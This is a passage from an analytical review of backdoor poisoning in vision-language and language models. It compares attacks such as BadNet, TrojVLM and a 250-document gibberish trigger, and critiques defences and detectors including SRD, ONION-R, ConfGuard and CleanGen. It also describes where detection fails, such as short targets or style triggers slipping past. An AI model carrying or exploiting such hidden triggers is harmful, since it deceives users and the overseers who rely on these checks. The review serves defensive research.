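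Lyu and colleagues implemented both attacks with a trigger as large as the whole image (for Blended, a Hello Kitty picture mixed into the photo), whereas the attacks that kept their captions intact used small patches. A full-size trigger may hide the features the model needs to describe the scene, leaving it able to write only a generic sentence around the target. If so, some of the semantic drift in published results comes from the trigger covering the picture rather than from the target text.

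### When the clean captions are the bad ones

In the VLOOD paper's Flickr8k results, a model backdoored with BadNet captions triggered images better than clean ones, a reversal that would confuse most detectors. Its CIDEr score is 109.6 on triggered images and 50.0 on clean ones, compared with 113.5 for a clean model.

Lyu and colleagues trained these models on 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned examples from a different dataset, to imitate an attacker without access to the original training data. They attribute the loss of quality in rival attacks to such unfamiliar data. This might explain poor captions in general, but not why captions of triggered images are unaffected. The scoring could contribute to the difference, because the researchers deleted the target text only from captions of triggered images, so any fragment of it in a clean image's caption would have lowered the model's score.

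On COCO, BadNet put the full target text in the captions of 32.8% of clean images, which makes the attack noticeable in normal use, even without a detection score. VLOOD, which the researchers designed to avoid these side effects, never produced the target text for clean images in the three captioning datasets, and its captions for those images scored about as well as the clean model's.

The attacks rank in the same order on visual question answering as on captioning, but the gaps are smaller. Scores measure agreement with human answers. On the OK-VQA dataset, a clean model scores 45.0. On triggered images, VLOOD scores 43.1, BadNet 41.2, Blended 19.6 and Shadowcast 19.2. Blended and Shadowcast lose about 95% of their CIDEr in captioning but keep more than 40% of the clean score here, probably because the question gives the model clues to the answer. A model that cannot make out the picture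 can still guess that a banana is yellow, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of an attack than a caption about the wrong scene.

### Asking GPT-4 whether the meaning survived

Word overlap is a crude substitute for meaning, so Lyu and colleagues checked it against GPT-4's judgments. They gave GPT-4 randomly chosen pairs of captions, one from a backdoored model and one from a benign model, and asked whether the two were similar. They told it to answer yes if the captions had a similar meaning, if one paraphrased the other, or if one contained part of the other's meaning. The dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* also includes this check.

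These are the results for Flickr8k, with the CIDEr score in brackets after each GPT-4 score:

| Attack | Clean images | Triggered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 0.43 (50.0) | 0.90 (109.6) |
| Blended | 0.76 (105.1) | 0.00 (6.9) |
| Shadowcast | 0.83 (104.9) | 0.00 (6.9) |
| VLOOD | 0.90 (115.0) | 0.92 (110.7) |

The GPT-4 and CIDEr results broadly agree, and both show the BadNet reversal. However, an attack detector based on shared meaning would have caught Blended and Shadowcast every time, missed nearly all VLOOD captions, and flagged BadNet mainly when there was no trigger. The clause about partial meaning makes the check especially lenient towards insertion attacks, since a correct description with a stray phrase added still contains the correct meaning.

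Measures that agree on average can still disagree on individual captions. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which they think BLEU would mislead. One caption describes people crossing a street in front of a neon sign for a pharmacy, and the other describes a building with the same sign. GPT-4 answered that the captions were different, although they share much of their wording. In another pair, one caption describes two young girls playing on the grass, and the other describes two young girls dancing on it. GPT-4 again answered that they were different, which the researchers count as a mistake.

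BLEU-4 rates the pharmacy captions, which have different subjects, well above the captions about the girls, which nearly match. The pharmacy captions share one four-word sequence, "a neon sign that", and several shorter ones, and they score about 22 with either caption as the reference. The captions about the girls share "two young girls" and "in the grass", but the verb in between differs, so they have no four-word sequence in common. Their score is zero without the smoothing that some versions of BLEU apply to single sentences.

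GPT-4's verdict on the pharmacy pair is also debatable. Both captions mention the sign, so one contains part of the other's meaning, and GPT-4 should have answered yes if the prompt is taken literally. The researchers do not state how many pairs they tested or compare GPT-4's answers with human judgements, so the check is reasonable for testing broad trends but weak evidence about any particular caption.

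### When gibberish is the goal

In all of these experiments, damage to the caption was a side effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attack meant only to make the output incoherent. The work, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used text-only models.

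The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. To measure success, they let the finished model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity per token:

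$$\Delta = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{with trigger}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{without trigger}}$$

A rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

This attack also raises perplexity when the backdoored model scores its own output, because random tokens, unlike a fixed phrase, have no pattern to memorise. The model can only spread its probability across the vocabulary, which raises the perplexity whichever model does the scoring. Perfect imitation of the random text would imply a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, around 200,000. The measured values were in the hundreds, so the models' gibberish was much less random than the gibberish in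 their training data.

The captioning results look surprisingly bad beside these figures. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the larger models' perplexity without the trigger was below about 30. From a starting point of 25, a rise of 50 triples perplexity, which scores 0.33 on the fluency scale that Xu and colleagues use. TrojVLM captions, which mostly still describe the photo, average 0.39. The comparison is loose because the two studies scored different kinds of text, but the result is plausible. Perplexity is averaged over words, so one inserted phrase can raise it as much in a dozen-word caption as widespread disorder does in a long passage. The full gibberish attack scores much lower. With 500 poisoned documents, the largest models ended with a perplexity of roughly 370 after the trigger, a ratio below 0.1.

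A gap this large can also appear without a backdoor. In the charts for the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity after the trigger was already between about 200 and 350 near the start of training, when the model had been trained on hardly any poisoned documents. It then fell below 100 and rose again only once the backdoor took hold. The early peak most likely occurred because a barely trained model handles a strange string at the end of a prompt poorly. A defender who found that an odd word raised perplexity would need to rule out this harmless cause.

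Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. For this attack, they counted how often the language changed instead of measuring perplexity. They describe the gibberish attack as a collapse in the range of text the model generates, and the switch to German as a targeted shift. A switch to German after an English prompt is easy to notice, but the German itself may contain no errors, so a fluency score computed by a language model that knows German could miss it entirely.

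## A defence trained on the fluency and consistency score

A low fidelity score on triggered images could have a cause other than the backdoor, such as a full-size trigger that hides the picture. A stronger test is to raise the score deliberately and see whether the backdoor weakens. Xu and colleagues do roughly this in Semantic Reward Defense (SRD). They train a program to cover parts of an image in whatever way raises the caption's fidelity score, then retrain the backdoored model on the covered images. If the score tracks the backdoor, the attack should succeed less often after retraining.

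### From a caption score to a mask

Xu and colleagues trained the program on 3,000 images they had poisoned themselves. They inserted the target word into a human-written caption and left the other words unchanged, so these examples look more like TrojVLM's than like a stock sentence.

The program places red blocks on each image, in four sizes from 20 to 80 pixels, and doesn't need to know where the trigger is. OpenFlamingo's image encoder is a version of CLIP, and earlier research had shown that CLIP responds strongly to red circles drawn on images. A red block might weaken a trigger by covering it or by drawing the model's attention elsewhere.

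Placing a block is an all-or-nothing choice, so the usual method of adjusting parameters a little at a time does not apply directly. The program learns by reinforcement learning instead, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. Its core is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward $Q(s, a)$ that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Here $s$ is the image with the blocks placed so far, and $a$ is the position and size of the next block. After each placement, training moves the estimate towards

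$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the image with the new block, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The trained program picks the action with the highest estimate.

The reward depends on how much the blocks change the two components of the fidelity score. With $\Delta\mathrm{SC}$ for the change in consistency and $\Delta\mathrm{LF}$ for the change in fluency:

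$$r = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if } \Delta\mathrm{SC} \ge \alpha \text{ and } \Delta\mathrm{LF} \ge \beta \\ 1 \text{ or } 2 & \text{if only one of them reaches its threshold} \\ -1 \text{ or } -2 & \text{if either falls significantly} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1 and 0.2. Blocks that raise consistency from 0.50 to 0.75 and fluency from 0.40 to 0.80 receive the full 3 points.

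This rule never checks whether the target text is still in the caption, so the results are evidence about the score. However, the rule requires a clean model's caption for each training image.

Finally, Xu and colleagues run the trained program over the whole poisoned dataset and retrain the backdoored model on the result. The score is not used in this step, so it can affect the finished model only through the positions and sizes of the blocks. The step also limits who can use the method. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes SRD among the defences that need the training data or some way of intervening on the trigger, and a user who has only downloaded a finished model may have neither.

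### Results by attack

Without a defence, all six attacks succeeded on at least 96% of triggered COCO images. These are the results after SRD, again on triggered images:

| Attack | Attack success | Consistency | Fluency | Fidelity | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 45.7 | 44.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| Blended | 57.4 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 42.5 |
| TrojVLM | 3.6 | 60.4 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 83.0 |
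| VLOOD | 38.5 | 51.7 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 80.8 |
| Shadowcast | 5.6 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 96.2 |
| VL-Trojan | 31.3 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 |

TrojVLM and Shadowcast almost stopped working, while Blended still worked more than half the time. Results on Flickr30k were similar, ranging from 2.1% for TrojVLM to 62.8% for Blended.

Surprisingly, the attacks that survived were BadNet, Blended and VL-Trojan. They had the lowest initial fidelity, so a method that optimises fidelity had the most room to improve them. Their scores rose a lot, but the attacks still succeeded on 31% to 57% of triggered images. Trigger size does not explain this, since BadNet uses a small patch and Shadowcast alters the whole image. One possible reason is that the program was trained on captions with an inserted word. Another is that a shortcut covering the whole caption may be harder to disrupt than one covering a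 few words.

Fluency reflected the removal of the TrojVLM and VLOOD backdoors much better than consistency did. For TrojVLM, fluency doubled from 38.6 to 78.9 while consistency barely changed, from 59.3 to 60.4, as expected when an intrusive phrase disappears from an otherwise accurate description. For VLOOD, consistency fell from 56.4 to 51.7 even though attack success dropped by 61 points.

The defence lowered CIDEr on clean images by just under 15% on average, a drop that users would probably notice in ordinary use.

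Xu and colleagues compare SRD with three defences from image classification. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, CT (confusion training) looks for the poisoned examples, and VDC (versatile data cleanser) uses a multimodal model to find examples whose text does not match their image. The table below gives attack success on COCO for all four and for a version of SRD that places its blocks at random. A dash marks a missing result.

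| Attack | ABL | VDC | CT | Random blocks | SRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 99.2 | 97.4 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Blended | 98.9 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| TrojVLM | 65.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| VLOOD | – | – | – | 77.6 | 38.5 |
| Shadowcast | 20.0 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| VL-Trojan | 98.4 | – | 31.0 | – | 31.3 |

SRD has the lowest attack success in every row except the last, where CT ties with it. On Flickr30k, CT does better against VL-Trojan, with 19.9% attack success compared with 36.3% for SRD. Other defences also sometimes produce better captions than SRD, as with TrojVLM images, where CIDEr is about 91 after ABL or VDC and 83 after SRD.

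The VDC results are directly relevant to semantic drift because VDC tests whether text and image agree. It left BadNet's attack success at 97.4%, although it should have done well against an attack whose captions had lost nearly all connection with the photo. VDC may have missed enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to survive, or it may have adapted poorly from class labels to captions.

### Random blocks as a control

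The random version shows how much the score contributes. It keeps the red blocks and the retraining but removes the reward, so if the full defence reduces attack success further than the random version does, the difference comes from the learned placement.

For TrojVLM this reduction is 0.2 percentage points. Random blocks had already brought the attack down to 3.8%, and they left better captions, with a CIDEr of 92.7 against 83.0 for learned placement. The headline TrojVLM result is therefore almost no evidence that optimising the score weakens a backdoor. Learned placement removed another 5 points for Shadowcast, 13.5 for Blended, 27.8 for BadNet and 39.1 for VLOOD. The last three results are the main evidence in the score's favour.

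The choice of learning algorithm matters about as much. Xu and colleagues also tried PPO and SAC, two other common reinforcement-learning algorithms, in place of the deep Q-network. With SAC, VLOOD's success rate fell to 0.9%, compared with 38.5% for the main method. With PPO, TrojVLM still succeeded 42.3% of the time, so learned placement did much worse than random placement. A reward that reliably pointed towards the backdoor should give more similar results across algorithms, although one of the algorithms may have learned badly.

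It is unclear why random blocks work. The simplest explanation, that they hide the trigger, is doubtful. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an 80-pixel block has $145^2 = 21{,}025$ possible positions, and at most $61^2 = 3{,}721$ of them fully cover a 20-pixel patch. A single block of the largest size would therefore hide TrojVLM's trigger less than 18% of the time. Several blocks would hide it more often, but the trigger would probably still be visible in many poisoned examples, and very few can be enough to implant a backdoor.

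Partial changes may be enough, however. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) reports that backdoors depend heavily on the trigger looking the same in training and in use, so its defence slightly changes colours and randomly flips images during training. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds rather than from left to right. Masking the most influential image tokens during use sharply reduced attack success for three kinds of target, including inserted content. When the target was a refusal, attack success rose slightly again under very heavy masking, perhaps because a model that can see almost nothing is more likely to refuse.

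### Defences that never score a caption

Several 2026 defences support the idea that almost any well-placed disturbance weakens a backdoor, which would make SRD's success weaker evidence for the value of its fluency and consistency score. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly alter a patch of each training image and train the model so that its outputs for the original and altered versions do not become abnormally alike. An additional term keeps the model's probabilities from collapsing onto a few tokens. On COCO, this left BadNet at 48.7% and Blended at 58.6%, close to SRD's 45.7% and 57.4%. The setups differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the method reached those figures without comparing any caption with a clean one.

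A defence can go further and repair the model's weights. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 clean examples to find the adapter's output channels that are most sensitive to small disturbances, then resets them to their published values. Attack success on COCO fell to 1.7% or less for six attacks on two models, and clean CIDEr dropped by less than 4% in every case.

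Their controls help interpret SRD's results. Continuing to fine-tune on clean data left TrojVLM above 93% on both models, so further training alone does not remove that backdoor. Resetting randomly chosen channels cut TrojVLM to 3.4% on LLaVA-1.5, much as random blocks did on OpenFlamingo, but only to 67.8% on Qwen3-VL, a newer model. Random disruption can therefore look excellent as a defence on one model and poor on another. SRD's results come from a single model, so the near-tie between random and learned placement might not hold on others.

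Yang and colleagues locate the backdoor more exactly. They take the weight update, $\Delta W$, which is the difference between the suspect adapter's weights and the published ones, and split it into its main directions. They do the same for a model that they fine-tune on a few clean examples for between 2 and 16 steps. Most directions in the two updates lie within 30 degrees of each other, but in LLaVA-1.5 one direction in the backdoored update was more than 70 degrees away from its nearest counterpart. If the columns of $D$ are the mismatched directions, the repair is a single subtraction:

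$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W \, D D^{\top}$$

This reduced the success rates of six attacks, including BadNet, Blended, TrojVLM and VLOOD, to near zero. The attacks mostly failed too when the researchers kept only the mismatched directions, so the backdoor also relies on what the model learned for its normal task. The intervention is much more specific than SRD because it changes little beyond the component that carries the backdoor.

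### The same fidelity with and without a working attack

Comparing fidelity with attack success across conditions is a more direct check. Undefended TrojVLM has a fidelity of 49.0 and succeeds 99.8% of the time, while BadNet after SRD has a fidelity of 51.5 and succeeds 45.7% of the time. The fidelity scores are almost equal, although the TrojVLM model produces the target text more than twice as often.

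The score can also change while the backdoor remains. ABL lowered BadNet's fidelity from 29.9 to 18.9 and left attack success at 99.2%, so the defence damaged the captions without removing the target. Against TrojVLM, ABL cut attack success by about 35 points but raised fidelity by only 4.

Within a single attack, the score may still be informative. Suppose that every BadNet caption that still contains the target after SRD scores 29.9, the average without a defence. For the overall average to reach 51.5, the other captions must average

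$$\frac{51.5 - 0.457 \times 29.9}{0.543} \approx 69.7$$

This is close to the 74.7 that the same model scores on images without the trigger. The same calculation gives about 70 for both TrojVLM and VL-Trojan. The averages are therefore consistent with each caption either containing the target and scoring badly or having recovered and scoring nearly normally. But the bad scores start from different levels, around 30 for BadNet and 49 for TrojVLM. A cut-off of 40 would catch the average BadNet caption but miss the average TrojVLM caption, and a defender does not know in advance which attack was used.

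The defended scores, like the undefended ones, are not entirely consistent. Xu and colleagues report 59.8 for defended VLOOD in one table and 62.5 in another, and only 59.8 is the average of the two components. An earlier version of the paper has a wider gap for undefended TrojVLM, with 49.0 in one table and 41.4 in another. CIDEr and attack success also differ between those two tables, which suggests that they describe different training runs.

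## Detection tests that read only the output

The fidelity score requires a clean model's caption for the same image, which a defender rarely has. Some tests instead examine a single text on its own, either during or after generation. They look for words to which an outside language model assigns low probability and words that the backdoored model generates with near certainty, because an inserted target can leave either trace.

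### A threshold on perplexity

The simplest test computes the text's perplexity under an outside language model and flags the text if the result is too high. To decide what is too high, the defender scores a collection of clean texts and takes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A new text with perplexity $x$ then gets a Z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Wang and colleagues, who use this test as a baseline for ConfGuard, flag a text when $z$ exceeds 3.

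Suppose clean captions have a mean perplexity of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, which puts the threshold at 100. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, TrojVLM captions had about 2.6 times the perplexity of clean ones. At that ratio, a caption that would normally score 40 would score 104 and be flagged, but one that would normally score 30 would score 78 and pass.

Real perplexity scores vary far more than this. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early open language model, to score 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. The mean was 412 and the standard deviation was 3,546, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be over 11,000 and would catch almost nothing. Scores varied most for short texts. Those under 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, and a faultless ten-token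 sentence, about as long as many captions, scored 188.

A defender can avoid some of this variation by setting the threshold on captions rather than general prose, and by using the logarithm of perplexity so that a few extreme values don't dominate the standard deviation. The captions used to set the threshold also have to be formatted like those being tested, because a threshold set on captions that end in a full stop could misclassify captions that don't. When Wang, Deng and colleagues deleted the final punctuation mark from each passage, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280.

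### Length and repetition

Averaging dilutes a short insertion in a long text. In an earlier example, two target tokens with a probability of 0.0005 each raised the perplexity of a ten-token caption from 5 to 13.6. In a hundred-token answer, the same two tokens give

$$\exp\left(\frac{100 \ln 5 + 2 \ln 2000}{102}\right) \approx 5.6$$

which no sensible threshold would separate from 5.

Scoring smaller pieces of the text reduces this averaging problem. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, studied documents that an attacker plants in a database for a language model to consult. Averaging causes the same problem in these documents as in the outputs of a backdoored model. For one attack on a question-answering dataset, perplexity over the whole document missed 41% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 70% of the clean ones.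 The researchers then split each document in two and flagged it if either part had unusually high perplexity or if the perplexity of the two parts differed by an unusual amount. This missed 11% and wrongly flagged 4%. On two other datasets it missed about a third of the planted documents, again with few false alarms. Splitting matters less for a dozen-word caption, where an insertion is already a large share of the text.

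Repetition causes the opposite error. Each repeated token is easy to predict, so it adds one to the length of the text but almost nothing to its total improbability, and the average falls. Suppose the four tokens of "a brown dog runs" have a probability of 0.2 each the first time, 0.5 the second time and 0.95 the third time. The perplexity of the looping caption is

$$\exp\left(\frac{4 \ln 5 + 4 \ln 2 + 4 \ln (1/0.95)}{12}\right) \approx 2.2$$

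compared with 5 for the phrase on its own.

Wang, Deng and colleagues measured the same effect by repeating the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage. One extra copy lowered mean perplexity from 412 to 36, and twelve lowered it to 4.8. Some of that drop comes from the added length. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), even a long run of meaningless words in front of a short Chinese sentence cut perplexity from 17.2 to 5.9.

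A test that flags only high perplexity will miss many looping captions, because repetition tends to lower perplexity. Flagging unusually low values as well would catch some of them. Counting repeated phrases would be more direct and would not require a language model.

### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for individual words that make a text less fluent. Their method computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, deletes word $i$, and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

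$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A large positive score means the text is more fluent without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean text.

In the twelve-token caption from the earlier example, $p_0$ is 13.6. Deleting one of the two target tokens leaves ten ordinary tokens and one improbable one:

$$p_i = \exp\left(\frac{10 \ln 5 + \ln 2000}{11}\right) \approx 8.6, \qquad f_i \approx 5.0$$

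Deleting an ordinary token instead leaves both target tokens in a shorter text, so perplexity rises:

$$p_i = \exp\left(\frac{9 \ln 5 + 2 \ln 2000}{11}\right) \approx 14.9, \qquad f_i \approx -1.3$$

The target tokens clearly stand out. In the hundred-token answer, however, the score of a target token is only about 0.3, because dilution shrinks differences in perplexity as well as perplexity itself. (For simplicity, these calculations assume that deleting a token does not change the probabilities of the others.)

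Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the prompts of text classifiers, not to check generated text. In a poisoned prompt, the odd word is the trigger, and deleting it stops the backdoor from activating. In one film review, the trigger "mn" scored 148.8. But "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a poisoned one, so no single threshold can delete "mb" and keep "soccer".

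Such mistakes do little harm when the aim is to clean a prompt, since the classifiers' accuracy on clean text fell by only about one percentage point across their experiments. The mistakes matter more when the aim is detection. In an analysis of one attack on film reviews, ONION deleted at least one word from 78% of the poisoned reviews and 29% of the clean ones. A test that flagged every review ONION changed would have those detection and false-alarm rates.

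### Repeating the removal on captions

Deleting one word at a time works poorly on phrases, because the rest of the phrase is still out of place. For example, deleting "call" from "a brown dog runs along call this number now a sandy beach" puts "this" right after "runs along", and "this" becomes the improbable word.

Suppose the inserted phrase adds four tokens to a ten-token caption. "Call" has a probability of 0.0005, and the other three have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 because each follows fairly naturally from the last. The caption's perplexity is about 9.4. If deleting "call" lowers the probability of "this" from 0.1 to 0.001, perplexity falls only to 8.8. The suspicion score of "call" is about 0.5, a tenth of the score in the two-token example.

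Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, adapted the method to captions by repeating the deletion. Their version, ONION-R, works as follows:

1. Compute the caption's perplexity with LLaMA-2, an open language model. If it is 100 or less, stop.
2. Compute the suspicion score of every word. If the scores are all positive or all negative, stop.
3. Otherwise, delete the word with the highest score and return to step 1.
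4. After the last round, also delete everything between the first and last deleted positions.

The final step removes words such as "number" that may never have scored highly by themselves.

ONION-R reduced TrojVLM's attack success from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. It therefore found and broke up nearly all of the inserted phrases automatically, without access to the target text or the image. This is strong evidence that these two attacks leave a visible fault in the text.

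However, the figures measure only how often the target text survives, so a filter that deleted every caption would score 0%. They do imply that ONION-R changed at least 96% of the triggered TrojVLM captions and 90% of the VLOOD ones, so a test that flagged every changed caption would have detected at least that many. The test's false-alarm rate is unknown, because Tran and Nguyen do not report how often ONION-R changes a clean caption, in either the main paper or the supplement. They also do not report how good the captions are afterwards.

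Some harm seems likely. Short, correct sentences often have a perplexity above 100 under GPT-2, although LLaMA-2 is a stronger model and probably gives lower values. The rule about signs offers little protection for captions above the limit. Some clean sentences probably have both positive and negative scores, although Tran and Nguyen say the scores are all positive or all negative. Qi and colleagues found clean reviews containing words with positive scores, and deleting an ordinary word such as "of" usually makes a sentence less fluent.

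The last step can make a single wrong deletion much worse. If ONION-R deletes "number" from the caption about the dog and also wrongly deletes "brown", it then removes everything between them, leaving "a now a sandy beach". This stops the attack by removing the target text, but the caption no longer makes sense.

### The model's own certainty

Wang and colleagues' method, ConfGuard, uses the opposite trace, the "sequence lock" of a memorised target. Ordinary text has branching points, where several continuations are plausible and the probability of the most likely token drops.

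ConfGuard needs only a counter, which starts at zero. After each token, ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token. If the probability is above 0.99, the counter goes up by one, and otherwise it returns to zero. If the counter exceeds 10, ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model. If the text ends or reaches 50 tokens first, the output passes.

A flag therefore requires eleven near-certain tokens in a row. Since $0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$, the model must have given the whole sequence a probability of at least about 90% before generating it. This is rare in free conversation but can happen in a memorised quotation or standard wording.

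ConfGuard needs only a probability that many commercial services already provide, without any clean text or a second model. A response took 5.42 seconds without a defence, 5.44 with ConfGuard and 10.94 with ONION.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether averaging token probabilities would work as well as requiring an unbroken run of high ones. They replaced the counter with a perplexity test on a sliding window of ten tokens, using the suspect model's own probabilities. The equivalent threshold is a joint probability of $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. A window containing one token with a probability of 0.92 can meet this threshold if the other nine are almost certain, but that token would reset ConfGuard's counter. Both versions detected nearly all attacks. Across the three datasets, average false-alarm rates were 5% to 12% for the window and 2% to 8% for the counter, so the steadiness of the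 probabilities carries some information that their average loses.

Raising the probability threshold or the required length lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues recommend a probability threshold between 0.98 and 0.995. The best length was about 14 on two datasets and about 9 on the third.

These settings suit long targets. The targets in the experiments were a command that downloads and runs a script, the code for a hidden web button, and a sentence recommending a website. Captioning attacks often use much shorter ones, such as "banana", "you are under attack", and "bad model with backdoor injection", the longest of which is five words. Even if some of these words take two tokens, none of the targets is likely to produce a run of eleven near-certain tokens unless the model is unusually sure of the words around it. A defender could require a run of only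 four or five tokens, but false alarms would probably rise because ordinary captions contain stock phrases such as "in front of a". ConfGuard's results come from text-only models and do not show how it would perform on captions.

### Four methods on the same model

Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with the perplexity threshold, ONION and CleanGen on Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. CleanGen comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, and it combines the two traces by comparing the suspect model with a reference model. Each token gets a suspicion score:

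$$s_t = \frac{P(w_t \mid w_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(w_t \mid w_{<t})}$$

If a token's score is 20 or more, the reference model replaces the token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so only tokens with a reference-model probability of 0.05 or less can be replaced. If the suspect model gives a target token a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.0005, the score is 0.99 / 0.0005 = 1,980. With the same reference probability, the first token of a randomly placed target would score 200, though its probability in the suspect model is only 0.1.

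In their own tests of five attacks, Li, Xu and colleagues used CleanGen to reduce the attacks' success rates from between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when the prompt contained no trigger. It repairs text rather than detecting backdoors, so Wang and colleagues turned it into a detector by comparing each original output with CleanGen's version and flagging the pair if their similarity in meaning was below 0.4.

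The experiments used a chat dataset, UltraChat, and two multiple-choice datasets, SocialIQA on social situations and CommonsenseQA on general knowledge. 10% of the training examples were poisoned, always with the script command as the target. The table gives average detection and false-alarm rates over five triggers: rare words, an unusual sentence structure, and three writing styles (biblical, Shakespearean and poetic).

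| Method | Chat: detection | Chat: false alarms | SocialIQA: detection | SocialIQA: false alarms | CommonsenseQA: detection | CommonsenseQA: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 54.3 | 15.0 | 88.9 | 53.0 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| ONION | 19.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| CleanGen | 71.0 | 2.4 | 94.5 | 16.3 | 80.3 | 54.4 |
| ConfGuard | 99.3 | 5.3 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 97.0 | 7.8 |

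ConfGuard is clearly the best of the four here. The other rows are a less reliable guide to how well each method can work.

The perplexity baseline flags high perplexity, and its stated rule is a Z-score above 3. One sentence in the appendix describes "excessively high fluency" as suspicious, which would instead mean flagging low perplexity.

That rule should not produce false-alarm rates above 50%. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+3^2)$, or 10%, of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean. If the clean test inputs had resembled the clean reference texts, the false-alarm rate would have stayed near or below 10%. The reference texts must therefore have been quite different from the test inputs. Better reference texts would probably have made the false-alarm rate much lower, but they might have lowered the detection rate too.

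The baseline also seems to have scored the prompts, not the outputs. In these attacks the target replaces the whole answer, so every successful output is the same text with the same perplexity, and a test on outputs should catch nearly all of them or nearly none. But detection varied with the trigger, and with the script command as the target on SocialIQA, it ranged from 80% for Shakespearean style to 99% for rare words. Changing the target made little difference when the trigger was a sentence structure (94.0%, 94.2% and 94.0% for the three targets). We would expect this pattern if the test scored the prompts. If so, the perplexity row is weak evidence about whether perplexity can expose a poisoned output.

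CleanGen's false alarms on CommonsenseQA probably have a different cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suspect and reference models answered clean questions differently because they differed in size and training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this explanation in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. They gave CleanGen a clean reference model suited to the same task, and it reduced the success of three attacks to zero with almost no change in performance on clean prompts. However, they did not test CleanGen as a detector.

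ConfGuard's false-alarm rates depend partly on answer length. On the multiple-choice datasets, the model learned to answer clean questions with "The answer is" and the chosen option. Many of these answers would be too short to contain eleven near-certain tokens, so they could not trigger a false alarm however confident the model was. The chat result of 5.3% is therefore more relevant to ordinary use. The rate also depends on the model, averaging 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model had already seen similar questions in training.

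The detection rates fit the idea that exposure to the target creates the certainty. At a 10% poisoning rate, the target appeared roughly 10,000 times during training on SocialIQA, 4,000 times on the chat data and 1,900 times on CommonsenseQA. Detection was lowest on CommonsenseQA and approached 100% there only when the poisoning rate reached about 15%. An attack that needs only a few poisoned examples could therefore be harder to detect.

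### Why ONION works on captions but not on prompts

ONION-R broke up almost every inserted phrase in the captioning experiments, while ONION detected between 4% and 20% of attacks in the comparison above. These results are compatible because Tran and Nguyen applied ONION-R to the caption, which contains the attacker's phrase, while Wang and colleagues applied ONION to the prompt, which contains the trigger. ONION never scored the script command for suspicion, although it was the strangest text in the experiment, because the command was in the output.

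Four of the five triggers were a sentence structure or a writing style, so there was no odd word to delete. Other studies of prompts found the same weakness. *RAP* (2021) reports that ONION worked well against rare words but failed against natural sentences, which hardly change perplexity. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), ONION missed most triggers that preserved the prompt's syntax.

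Liu, Li and colleagues report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate of about 5%. ONION detected 51% and 52% of prompts with inserted trigger words on two classification datasets, but only 10% on a dataset of general instructions. It detected 2% to 6% of prompts whose trigger was a sentence structure, an emotional tone or the fixed phrase "Current year: 2024". For the fixed phrase on one dataset, the detection and false-alarm rates were both 5.8%, so the test did no better than chance.

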